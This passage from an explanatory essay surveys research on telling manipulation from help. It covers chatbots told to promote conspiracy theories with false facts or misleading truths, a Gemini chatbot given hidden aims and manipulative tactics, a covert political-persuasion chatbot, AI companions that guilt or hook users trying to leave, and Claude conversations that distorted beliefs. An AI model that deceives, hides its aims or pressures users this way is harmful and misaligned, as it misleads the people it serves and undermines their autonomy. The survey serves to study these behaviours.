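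Arguing against a theory changed these posts a great deal, but arguing for it had little effect. An observer who read the posts would therefore know more than one who saw only the belief ratings, just as an observer at the fork learns more by watching what happens after the traveller turns back.

The posts may not reveal dishonesty as such. People may be reluctant to promote a conspiracy theory in public even when they have started to believe it. If so, honest persuasion could produce the same reluctance whenever the truth is embarrassing. For example, a patient whose doctor convinces them that they drink too much would be unlikely to post about it. The posts were also imaginary, and people may be braver or more careful with real ones.

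### Correcting the misled participants

After the final questions, the researchers told everyone who had talked to a misleading chatbot that it might have used false information. These participants then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. One participant was at first 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. The misleading chatbot raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

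On average, the correction in the first study cut belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. In the second study, the correction cut belief by 15.4 points, leaving it 3.2 points below its starting level.

The correction not only disclosed the deception but also argued against the theory, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that dishonest influence doesn't survive disclosure. The same kind of argument had lowered belief by about 12 points among people who had not been misled. In the first three studies, only the misled participants received a correction, so those studies can't show whether a second chatbot that argued just as hard would have undone honest persuasion too.

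### When the chatbot has to be accurate

In the third study, the instruction to be accurate reduced the rise in belief by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, but made little difference to the chatbot's success in arguing against the theories. So the size of the shift did distinguish the two groups here, at least on average. The symmetry in the first two studies seems to have depended on the chatbot's freedom to lie. (Costello and colleagues treat this study as exploratory, because they did not register a separate plan for it in advance.)

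*Just the Facts* (2026), by some of the same researchers, helps explain why that freedom mattered. In its experiments, chatbots with different instructions argued against conspiracy theories. A chatbot that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, still lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the ordinary version. A chatbot that had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was much less effective. If facts account for most of the persuasion, an invented fact should work as well as a real one, as long as the listener can't tell the difference. Taking away invented facts would then mainly weaken the side that needs them.

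The accurate chatbot still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. In an earlier version of their paper, Costello and colleagues attribute this partly to *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. A chatbot can emphasise suspicious details, leave out context, or put two facts side by side as if one explained the other. At the fork, a farmer could truthfully say that a flood had carried the bridge away, without mentioning that this happened ten years ago and that the village has since built a new one. Checking each statement, as the fact-checking program did, would not detect this kind of deception.

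The same earlier version reports that in about 15% of conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it did not really promote it. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the chatbot often supported the theory at first, then argued against it as it brought in the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points across all the conversations where the chatbot failed to promote it.

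### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, varied the chatbot's methods while keeping its aim the same. This removes the problem of opposite directions. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a question about public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

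- **Manipulative instructions.** A chatbot based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to oppose a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Plain instructions.** The same chatbot had a hidden aim but no instruction to use those tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Cards.** There was no chatbot, and people turned over cards with short arguments that mostly favoured one side.

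The researchers calculated two kinds of score. One, which they call *propensity*, is the share of the chatbot's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics. These include appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. The researchers used a language model to identify the tactics, after comparing its judgements with those of human readers.

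The other score, *efficacy*, is how often people changed their minds or acted accordingly, compared with people who had only seen the cards. The researchers counted people as changing their minds if they switched sides or became more confident in a view they already leaned towards. In the policy experiments, people could act by signing a petition and donating part of their bonus payment to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could stake bonus money on the investment plan they had just chosen. The campaign groups and investments were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

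The researchers measured propensity, the share of the chatbot's replies that contained a manipulative tactic, only in the policy experiments. It was 30.3% with manipulative instructions and 8.8% with plain instructions. Yet the two chatbots did not differ significantly in any of the four policy outcomes, which included changed minds, signatures and donations.

Results on the other topics were less uniform. In the finance experiments, manipulative instructions made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held, but no more likely to change sides or stake more money. In the health experiments, manipulative instructions made people more likely to change sides. Akbulut and colleagues therefore conclude only that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict success.

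These chatbots are better matched than the ones that discussed conspiracy theories, since they argued for the same conclusions and had similar effects. But the plain chatbot was not fully honest, because it concealed its aim and used a manipulative tactic in about one reply in eleven. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If tactics were equally likely in every reply, about 37% of five-reply conversations with the plain chatbot would contain at least one, compared with 84% for the manipulative chatbot. The experiment therefore compares more manipulation with less, and a comparison with none might have turned out differently.

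Participants were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt the people and institutions around them. These correlations do not show that guilt puts people off, because the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Some of the correlations may also be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for the number they tested.

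Akbulut and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call their second score "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because a conversation may contain sound arguments as well as manipulative tactics. The score measures influence in general, counting everyone who changed their mind or behaviour after a conversation. Someone who signs a petition after a good argument and a guilt trip adds one to the score, whichever one persuaded them.

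The health experiments also show how much a measured effect depends on what researchers compare it with. People who talked to the plain chatbot were less likely to strengthen their views than people who read the cards. The cards for this topic contained what looked like reviews from other users, and were unusually persuasive. If the cards had been weaker, the chatbot's measured effect would have been larger, even with the same conversations. Responses also varied by country, with people in India differing from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, though the chatbot's task was much the same.

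### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All these conversations took place in a single sitting, with people who knew they were in a study and had a topic to discuss. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group did the same, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their view.

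The eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary), and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. For a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

KL divergence would exaggerate this contrast, because for small shifts it grows roughly with the square of the change. If half of the participants had supported the policy at the start, the hidden campaign's 1-point shift would give a divergence of about 0.0003 bits, and the open conversation's 21-point shift about 0.13 bits. By this measure, the open conversation would have around 450 times as much influence as the hidden campaign.

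Most people would object more to the hidden campaign. The users came to the chatbot for help with something else and didn't know it was trying to change their politics. On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, the campaign is clearly manipulation and the open conversation is not. Ranking the two by the size of their effect would put them in the wrong order. A small average effect can also change many people's views, since a shift of 1 percentage point among a million users is 10,000 people.

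But the experiment doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion, because the two groups probably also differed in how much argument they encountered. The hidden chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas the open one could spend a whole conversation on it. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

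To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to keep the conversations the same and change only what people know about them. In one version of the experiments in *Just the Facts*, participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Their belief in a conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, about 1.8 points less than in the ordinary version. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, though the warning could plausibly have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points.

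*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing the intention to persuade does make a chatbot less persuasive. The experiment used 60 British policy issues on which chatbots had previously been especially persuasive. One form of disclosure showed participants the chatbot's instructions before they began. People may respond more strongly to seeing the instructions than to a general warning, or they may be more wary about politics than about conspiracy theories.

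Hidden influence can also be large, as in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which a chatbot promoted sponsored books. The participants had come to choose a book, so the chatbot could try to persuade each of them just before they decided. The political chatbot rarely had such an opportunity, and would have had none with a user who never mentioned the economy.

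## How people judge influence when its effect is held fixed

The matched pairs matter only if people judge the two cases in each pair differently. The participants who talked to misleading chatbots rated them no worse than truthful ones, but they didn't yet know which kind they had used. Psychologists have also run experiments in which people know or can work out how the influence worked, and in which its effect is the same or nearly the same across cases.

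### Helping and hindering

In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026) showed people short scenes with two characters, Red and Blue. Red has to reach a star before time runs out, and only Blue can move the boxes that may block the way. Separate groups of participants judged whether Blue was trying to help or hinder, whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, and how responsible Blue was for the result.

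In two of the scenes, Blue clearly tries to help and Red reaches the star. People held Blue more responsible when Red could not have succeeded alone than when Red could have. In another scene, Blue tries to get in the way but Red still reaches the star, and people held Blue barely responsible for that success.

Wu and colleagues argue that people combine two judgements, one about what Blue intended and one about how much difference Blue made. In their first experiment, the best-fitting formula was roughly

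$$\text{responsibility}=2.7+0.69\times\text{intention}+0.25\times\text{difference}$$

All three quantities run from 0 to 100. "Intention" is how sure people are that Blue meant to bring about the result, and "difference" is how sure they are that the result would have been different without Blue. If the difference score stays at 90, the formula gives Blue a responsibility of 87 when the intention score is also 90, but only 32 when the intention score is 10.

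The table shows how closely four versions of the model matched people's average judgements of responsibility:

| What the model uses | Correlation in experiment 1 | Correlation in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Observable features only | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The version that uses only the difference made is closest to a measure of influence, since it compares what happened with what would have happened without Blue. It cannot distinguish unnecessary help from a failed attempt to hinder, because Red would have reached the star anyway in both cases. The version that uses only intention cannot distinguish necessary from unnecessary help. The observable features (the result, the number of steps each character took and how far the boxes moved) predicted people's judgements worst, though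 a longer list might have done better.

In the second experiment, the characters also think about each other's plans. Blue might pick up a box as if to clear the way and then leave it where it was, so that Red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue hinders Red only by creating a false expectation. The difference Blue made had more weight (0.55) than Blue's intention (0.38). The combined model was the best on average, but it best described only 14 of the 50 participants. For the other 36, a model with just one of the two factors fitted better. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were less certain about both factors in these more complicated scenes and differed in which they relied on.

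Nobody told the participants what Blue wanted. They inferred it from Blue's movements, apparently by assuming that Blue acted sensibly to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann say people share this kind of normative assumption. A behaviour-only measure lacks such evidence.

A third experiment showed that the history between the two characters also matters. All the participants judged a scene in which Red fails, but some had first watched a round in which Blue helped or hindered Red in the same way. Those participants held Red more responsible for the failure (73 out of 100, compared with 44) and Blue less responsible (50, compared with 60). If people judge lies in the same way, they will have less sympathy for a traveller who falls for the same farmer's lie a second time.

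These experiments measured responsibility for a result, which is not quite the same as moral character. People can hold a helper as responsible for a success as they hold a saboteur for a failure.

### True answers that mislead

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), a study of negotiation, comes closer to the pairs at the fork. In it, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. The buyer planned to develop it commercially, and the students asked whether that was the plan.

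Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered, meaning they misled the seller with true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. After learning what the buyer had really planned, they rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
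|---|---|---|---|
| True | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| False | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The misleading answer and the lie had nearly the same effect on beliefs and prices, and sellers judged them about equally harshly. The 0.7-point difference in honesty ratings was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, the true difference could be as large as 1.5 points. Sellers' willingness to negotiate with the same buyer again fell by the same amount in both groups, about 2.1 points out of 7.

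Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Their opinions changed after the influence had had its effect, because of what they found out about the buyer. The results also suggest that people care about something else more than literal truth. The farmer who truthfully mentions a flood from ten years ago would probably get little credit for accuracy from a traveller who found out.

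People judge a misleading but true statement less harshly when they imagine making it than when they imagine hearing it. In another of the experiments, 258 people imagined either selling a used car or buying one. The seller answered a question about engine problems by truthfully saying that the car had started easily in freezing weather the week before, but didn't mention that it had twice needed a mechanic. Asked to rate how ethical the seller was on a seven-point scale, those playing the seller gave an average of 3.4, and those playing the buyer gave 2.5. In a separate experiment, would-be sellers rated a misleading true answer at 4.1 and an outright lie at 2.1, a much larger gap than the students on the receiving end saw. A company assessing its own messages might therefore be too lenient with those that are accurate but misleading.

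People also care about what the other person is entitled to be told. Rogers and colleagues asked 255 people to imagine making the same misleading statement about the engine in two versions of a sale. In both, the buyer said they assumed the engine had problems, and left believing it had not had any recently. In one version, the buyer also asked, "Is that correct?" People rated their own conduct at 2.7 if the buyer had asked and 3.4 if not. They also felt less obliged to mention the engine if the buyer had not asked about it.

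Questions about data in other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the authors, later led her co-authors to publish who collected the data for their joint work. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she was not involved in collecting the data for any of its six main experiments, and the fourth does not know.

### Whether an order counts as force

Judgements of coercion are less straightforward, because people's moral views can affect whether they think someone was forced to act. In Phillips and Knobe's *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom* (2009), a hospital's chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and hospital rules require doctors to obey. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and doesn't want her to recover, but knows the drug will cure her. In the other, the doctor likes the patient but knows the drug will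 kill her. Both doctors obey against their own wishes.

People were more inclined to agree that the doctor "was forced" to prescribe the drug when it cured the patient (4.9 out of 7) than when it killed her (2.9). The order, the rules and the doctor's obedience were the same in both versions. A separate group was also more inclined to say that the doctor had no real option of refusing when the drug cured the patient (5.5, compared with 2.9).

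The same happened when the pressure came from a storm and a captain had to lighten his ship or it would sink. People tended to agree that he was forced to throw his wife's expensive cargo overboard (4.6), but not that he was forced to throw his wife overboard (1.9).

These were small experiments, with 52 to 60 people each, but Mandelkern and Phillips (2018), in *Sticky situations*, ran a larger one with 812 people. This time the captain orders a sailor to throw either the cargo or the passengers overboard. Participants rated their agreement with two statements, from 0 to 100, in one order or the other. The table gives the average for whichever statement people read first:

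| Statement | Cargo | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| "The sailor was forced to throw the cargo/passengers overboard by the captain" | 76 | 44 |
| "The captain forced the sailor to throw the cargo/passengers overboard" | 64 | 61 |

The difference between cargo and passengers was 32 points when the statement began with the sailor and 3 points when it began with the captain, though the two statements seem to mean the same thing.

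Mandelkern and Phillips think this need not be a mistake. On their account, someone is forced to do something only if they cannot refrain, and what people count as possible depends partly on what they have in mind. People usually treat doing the right thing as possible, so they think the sailor could have refused to drown the passengers. A sentence that begins with the captain draws attention to the order and his authority, which makes refusal seem less possible. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, propose a similar explanation for several such effects, including how moral judgement affects what people count as a cause.

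If this is right, "forced" works rather like the philosophers' moral baselines, because whether it applies depends partly on what the target ought to do. Someone who wants to know whether an influencer used coercion would do better to ask about the influencer than about the target, because the answer about the target also depends on whether the target should have resisted.

### Changing someone's mind with and without reasons

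Some experiments keep the result the same and vary the method of influence. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017), Murray and Lombrozo used stories in which an event leads a person to cause someone's death. In one, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The pill makes him want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over a table and kills a stranger. In another, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills the stranger to avoid being scalded.

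Across seven experiments, Murray and Lombrozo varied whether the first cause was a person, whether that person foresaw or intended the death, and how they brought it about. Several of these factors affected how responsible participants held the second person. Participants reduced the second person's responsibility most when the first person bypassed the second's own thinking, as the drug does. This fits the theory that manipulation bypasses reason, though a drug that creates a desire to kill is very different from flattery or a well-timed notification.

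*Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* (Niker, Reiner and Felsen, 2018) used more ordinary examples. About 400 people imagined that someone had swayed them against voting for their mayor. They considered the influence less manipulative and less objectionable if the person had given reasons. Another group of about 400 imagined a phone app that had a strong effect on what they ate. They were more comfortable with an app that sent them reasons for eating healthily than with one that flashed subliminal pictures of healthy food.

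People also found the same influence on their vote less manipulative if it came from a close friend who shared their worldview than if it came from an acquaintance whose views they didn't know. A follow-up experiment showed that familiarity alone did not explain this. Preferring influence from someone like-minded can be sensible, because a friend who wants the same things is more likely to give advice that suits you. It could also be favouritism, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

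### The same nudge under two presidents

Favouritism better explains some of the results in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017). In one experiment, 355 Americans read about a law that encouraged companies to enrol employees in retirement savings plans automatically, while letting them opt out. Some participants read that the Bush administration had enforced the law, and others that the Obama administration had. Both statements were true. The participants then rated automatic enrolment as a general policy tool, including how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was.

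The most liberal participants rated it about 0.5 standard deviations more favourably if they had read about Obama, and the most conservative rated it about 0.6 more favourably if they had read about Bush. This result was only just statistically significant, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment, with 462 people and five kinds of nudge, which varied the policy's purpose. For example, officials might tell people what others in their situation do, to increase the use of either food assistance for the poor or tax breaks for the rich. The researchers asked participants to put the example aside and judge the technique in general, but people still preferred techniques they had seen used for goals they supported.

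Tannenbaum and colleagues found the same bias even in 107 senior state and local government officials, and less certain evidence of it in 48 mayors. Some people also objected to nudges because they dislike government intervention in general. But when the nudges came with examples, ratings correlated more strongly with how much people liked the policy's goal (0.30) than with how libertarian they were (−0.10).

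### How good a standard these judgements are

People's judgements of influence therefore depend on morally relevant facts that behaviour-only measures leave out, such as intention, honesty and what the target is entitled to know. They also depend on political sympathies, which ought to be irrelevant. The morally relevant facts seem to have the larger effect. In the land negotiation, honesty ratings for the truthful and the paltering buyers differed by about 1.6 standard deviations, and in an online version by 1.1. In the experiment about the two presidents, the political bias was 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations for the most partisan members of the public and smaller for moderates. The comparison is rough, because the participants answered different questions and the truthful buyers also led sellers to ask for a better price.

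None of these experiments compares a warning with a threat of the same harm, so the evidence for that pair is indirect. Most of them also describe the influence to people who weren't subject to it, and the used-car experiment suggests that people who imagine being misled judge more harshly than people who imagine misleading someone.

Suppose a company asked people to label messages as manipulative or not, and used the labels to test a measure of influence. If the labellers knew which party sent each message, some of their labels would reflect their politics. Hiding the sender could help, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference between liberals' and conservatives' judgments of nudges when the descriptions left out the policy's goal and sponsor. But it would also hide relevant facts, such as whether a columnist or an employer predicted that a union would lead to job losses.

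A better check would change the sender's party but keep the sender's role and powers the same, as in the experiment with the two presidents. If the labels changed, the company would know that politics had affected them. It could then change the sender's role in a separate test, to see whether the labellers noticed the difference between a columnist and an employer.

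## Reminders and exploitative prompts in real products

A company that sends its users prompts can easily count what they do next, such as how many pay into an account, sign up for a service or stay in an app. In the hypothetical case of the language app, a notification had the same effect on a forgetful learner and on someone trying to quit. Experiments with real products and realistic copies of them let us check what we can learn from these counts, and what else an observer needs to know to tell help from exploitation.

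### Reminders to save

Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2016), in *Getting to the Top of the Mind*, ran field experiments with clients of three banks who had recently opened commitment savings accounts, in which people undertake to save towards a goal. Reminder messages made clients more likely to fulfil their commitment, particularly if the message mentioned both the savings goal and the financial incentive for reaching it. Describing the outcome as a gain or as a loss made no significant difference, and there was no evidence that additional late reminders helped.

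The outcome here is a fulfilled commitment. The clients had chosen to save, so the researchers could count a success by the clients' own standards. A behaviour-only measure, such as a count of deposits, would be less informative, because a bank could also increase deposits by falsely telling clients that it was about to close their accounts.

Even when clients fulfil their commitments, the result doesn't show how they were influenced, since the false message might get just as many of them to their goal. A commitment can also go out of date. If a client has since lost their job, a reminder that gets them to save money they need for rent may harm them.

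### Screens designed to get a sign-up

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, studied exploitative prompts. They define dark patterns as user interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it difficult for them to express their actual preferences, or manipulate them into doing something. The definition depends on what the designers know, which researchers cannot determine by counting sign-ups.

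Luguri and Strahilevitz found that mild dark patterns could double the number of people who signed up for a dubious service, and aggressive ones could quadruple it. Effective designs included hidden information, trick questions and obstruction, which makes it laborious to refuse. If 10% of people accepted the service on a plain screen, a mild design would raise this to 20% and an aggressive one to 40%. The divergences from the plain screen would be 0.06 and 0.45 bits.

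A company might double its sign-ups with an exploitative prompt or by repairing a button that didn't work on some phones. The number of new customers would be the same, but the repair helps people do what they were already trying to do. Someone who looked at the two screens could tell the difference at once. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that companies' settlements with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, include audits for dark patterns.

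Another of their findings suggests a behavioural test. When dark patterns were present, the design of the choice mattered more than the price. An observer could keep the screen the same and raise the price. If people are weighing up the offer, fewer should accept it, whereas people who have missed the price or misread the question will sign up regardless. This is close to Gorin's idea that manipulation fails to track reasons, though here the customers' response is what fails to track them. The test is not conclusive, because people who badly need a service may also accept it at almost any price.

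Cancellations are also worth checking, since someone who signed up by mistake will probably want to leave. But a company willing to make it hard to refuse may also make it hard to cancel, so few cancellations could mean either that customers are satisfied or that they can't find out how to cancel.

### When a user says goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these chatbots do when a user wants to leave. The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side, and ended each conversation with a goodbye.

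Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for tactics such as guilt, pressure to answer and hints that the user would miss something. Across five of the apps, they found at least one tactic in 37.4% of replies, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They found none on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish. This part of the study measures the messages' content, not their effect, because it involved no real users.

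To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and the researchers counted the seconds, messages and words that followed. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies, with the neutral one reworded, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

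| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon to leave | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

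Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, but they did not necessarily welcome the extra conversation. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. One user wrote, "Sorry that's a little creepy". A complaint like this raises the message count as much as a friendly question does.

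People's reported anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words but not for the extra time, which suggests they stayed briefly to object. The hint worked largely through curiosity. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, it made them more curious but no more likely to think continuing would be enjoyable. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

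None of the experiments included a *helpful* reason to stay. If a user had asked for help with a job interview, the chatbot could respond to their goodbye by pointing out that they hadn't yet practised the hardest question. That might also keep the user for another minute and a half, but their earlier request would distinguish it from the hint.

A user who says goodbye has stated what they want, and the language app had no such statement from its users. But in three sets of conversations with other chatbots, only 12% to 23% of the conversations contained a goodbye. People can also change their minds: everyone in the coded conversations who received the hint showed curiosity about it, and some may have been happy to stay. The participants had also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so their goodbyes were weaker evidence of a wish to leave than an ordinary user's would be.

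The most effective tactic, the hint, would probably not lead to more cancellations. People considered it more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it made them no more inclined to quit the app or complain about it to others. The reply in which the chatbot claimed to need the user had the smallest effect on the number of messages people sent and one of the largest on their intention to quit. People reported these intentions after reading a single exchange, and those who have used a companion for months may respond differently.

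### Regret and approval in conversations with Claude

A user who regrets what they did provides more direct evidence than one who leaves. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such evidence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, which they classified using Claude models. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time of the study.

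They consider a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. They distinguish this from a change in behaviour. Someone who switches from navigating by the stars to using GPS behaves differently and may lose a skill, but can still get where they want to go.

A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor influences what the patient believes and which treatments they can get, but a good doctor does not abuse it. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion that people were plotting against them, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one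 in 1,300.

The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

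Suppose two people ask a chatbot for a message ending a relationship, and both send it word for word. One is relieved to have found the right words, and the other soon feels the decision was never their own. This difference would show up in their later comments but not in a count of sent messages.

Regret is an imperfect guide. Someone may regret sending an honest message only because it got an angry reply. But most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, since people who don't realize they were deceived have no reason to regret it. Many people who do regret something will never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures a likely lower bound.

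They also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | Much lower |
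| Signs that the user had made an inauthentic value judgement | Much lower |

Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody asked the same users again weeks later, so the table doesn't show that users approved at the time and disapproved afterwards. The low ratings in the last two rows are also partly a result of how the conversations were selected, because the researchers often identified them by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Like Costello and colleagues' participants, who preferred the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories, these users seem not to have noticed a problem.

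A company that trained a chatbot to earn high ratings might therefore make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering, so this model's scores neither reflected users' apparent preference for such replies nor corrected for it.

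### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Regulators face the same problem as companies, because they have to prohibit manipulation without prohibiting every prompt that works. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI. Guidelines that the European Commission published that month break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

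- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

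Like Dahl's subtraction, the condition about behaviour compares what people do with what they would otherwise have done. The ban applies only if a technique changes someone's decision or is likely to do so.

The guidelines do not, however, require that the technique has already distorted behaviour, only that it is likely to or capable of doing so. Nor does an investigator have to show that a certain percentage of users changed their minds. The guidelines borrow from EU consumer law, which uses a non-statistical test of how an average consumer would typically react.

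The other conditions explain why a change in behaviour is not sufficient. Applied to some simple cases, they give roughly these results:

| Case | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | Changed decision? | Significant harm likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful reminder helps someone save | No | Yes | No |
| A hidden cue in an advert affects nobody and is unlikely to | Yes | No | No |
| A companion's hint delays a user by 82 seconds | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
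| A companion makes users dependent and puts them at risk of suicide | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last case clearly meets all the conditions, and the guidelines give a similar example. The truthful reminder changes people's decisions without impairing their ability to make them. An investigator therefore has to examine how the influence works as well as its effect, as with the American rule on employers' predictions.

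The hint is harder to classify, because the law covers only *material* distortion and the guidelines exclude minor influence. The guidelines also consider cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts and how vulnerable the people are. If the hint delayed someone by 82 seconds every day, the delays would add up to about eight hours a year. That might not matter to most users, but it could be part of a more serious pattern for someone already dependent on the app.

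One of the Commission's examples is a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. Under the guidelines, this is not manipulative if the program is open about the techniques and users freely consent. Using the same cues without users' knowledge or consent would be much harder to defend, even if users made the same progress. The ban would still not cover this unless it was likely to cause significant harm.

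The condition about harm also leaves out a lot of ordinary manipulation that people have reason to resent but that isn't dangerous enough to ban. If a navigation app invented a flood to keep drivers off a quiet road, and sent them on a five-minute detour, it would deceive them without harming them significantly. Article 5(1)(a) would not prohibit this, although consumer law might.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators extended the originally proposed ban on manipulation to cover unintended harmful effects. The guidelines accordingly cover a system that has picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from users' feedback. If the manipulation is incidental, a provider can avoid the ban by taking appropriate precautions against significant harm. An investigator would therefore want to know what the provider could have foreseen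 and what it did about it, neither of which appears in the users' behaviour.

*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. National authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the EU amended Article 5. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate intimate material without the consent of the person depicted, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that providers are liable if they intend a system to produce such material, or if it foreseeably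 does so and they lack reasonable safeguards. Unlike the ban on manipulation, these prohibitions apply whether or not the material changes anyone's behaviour.
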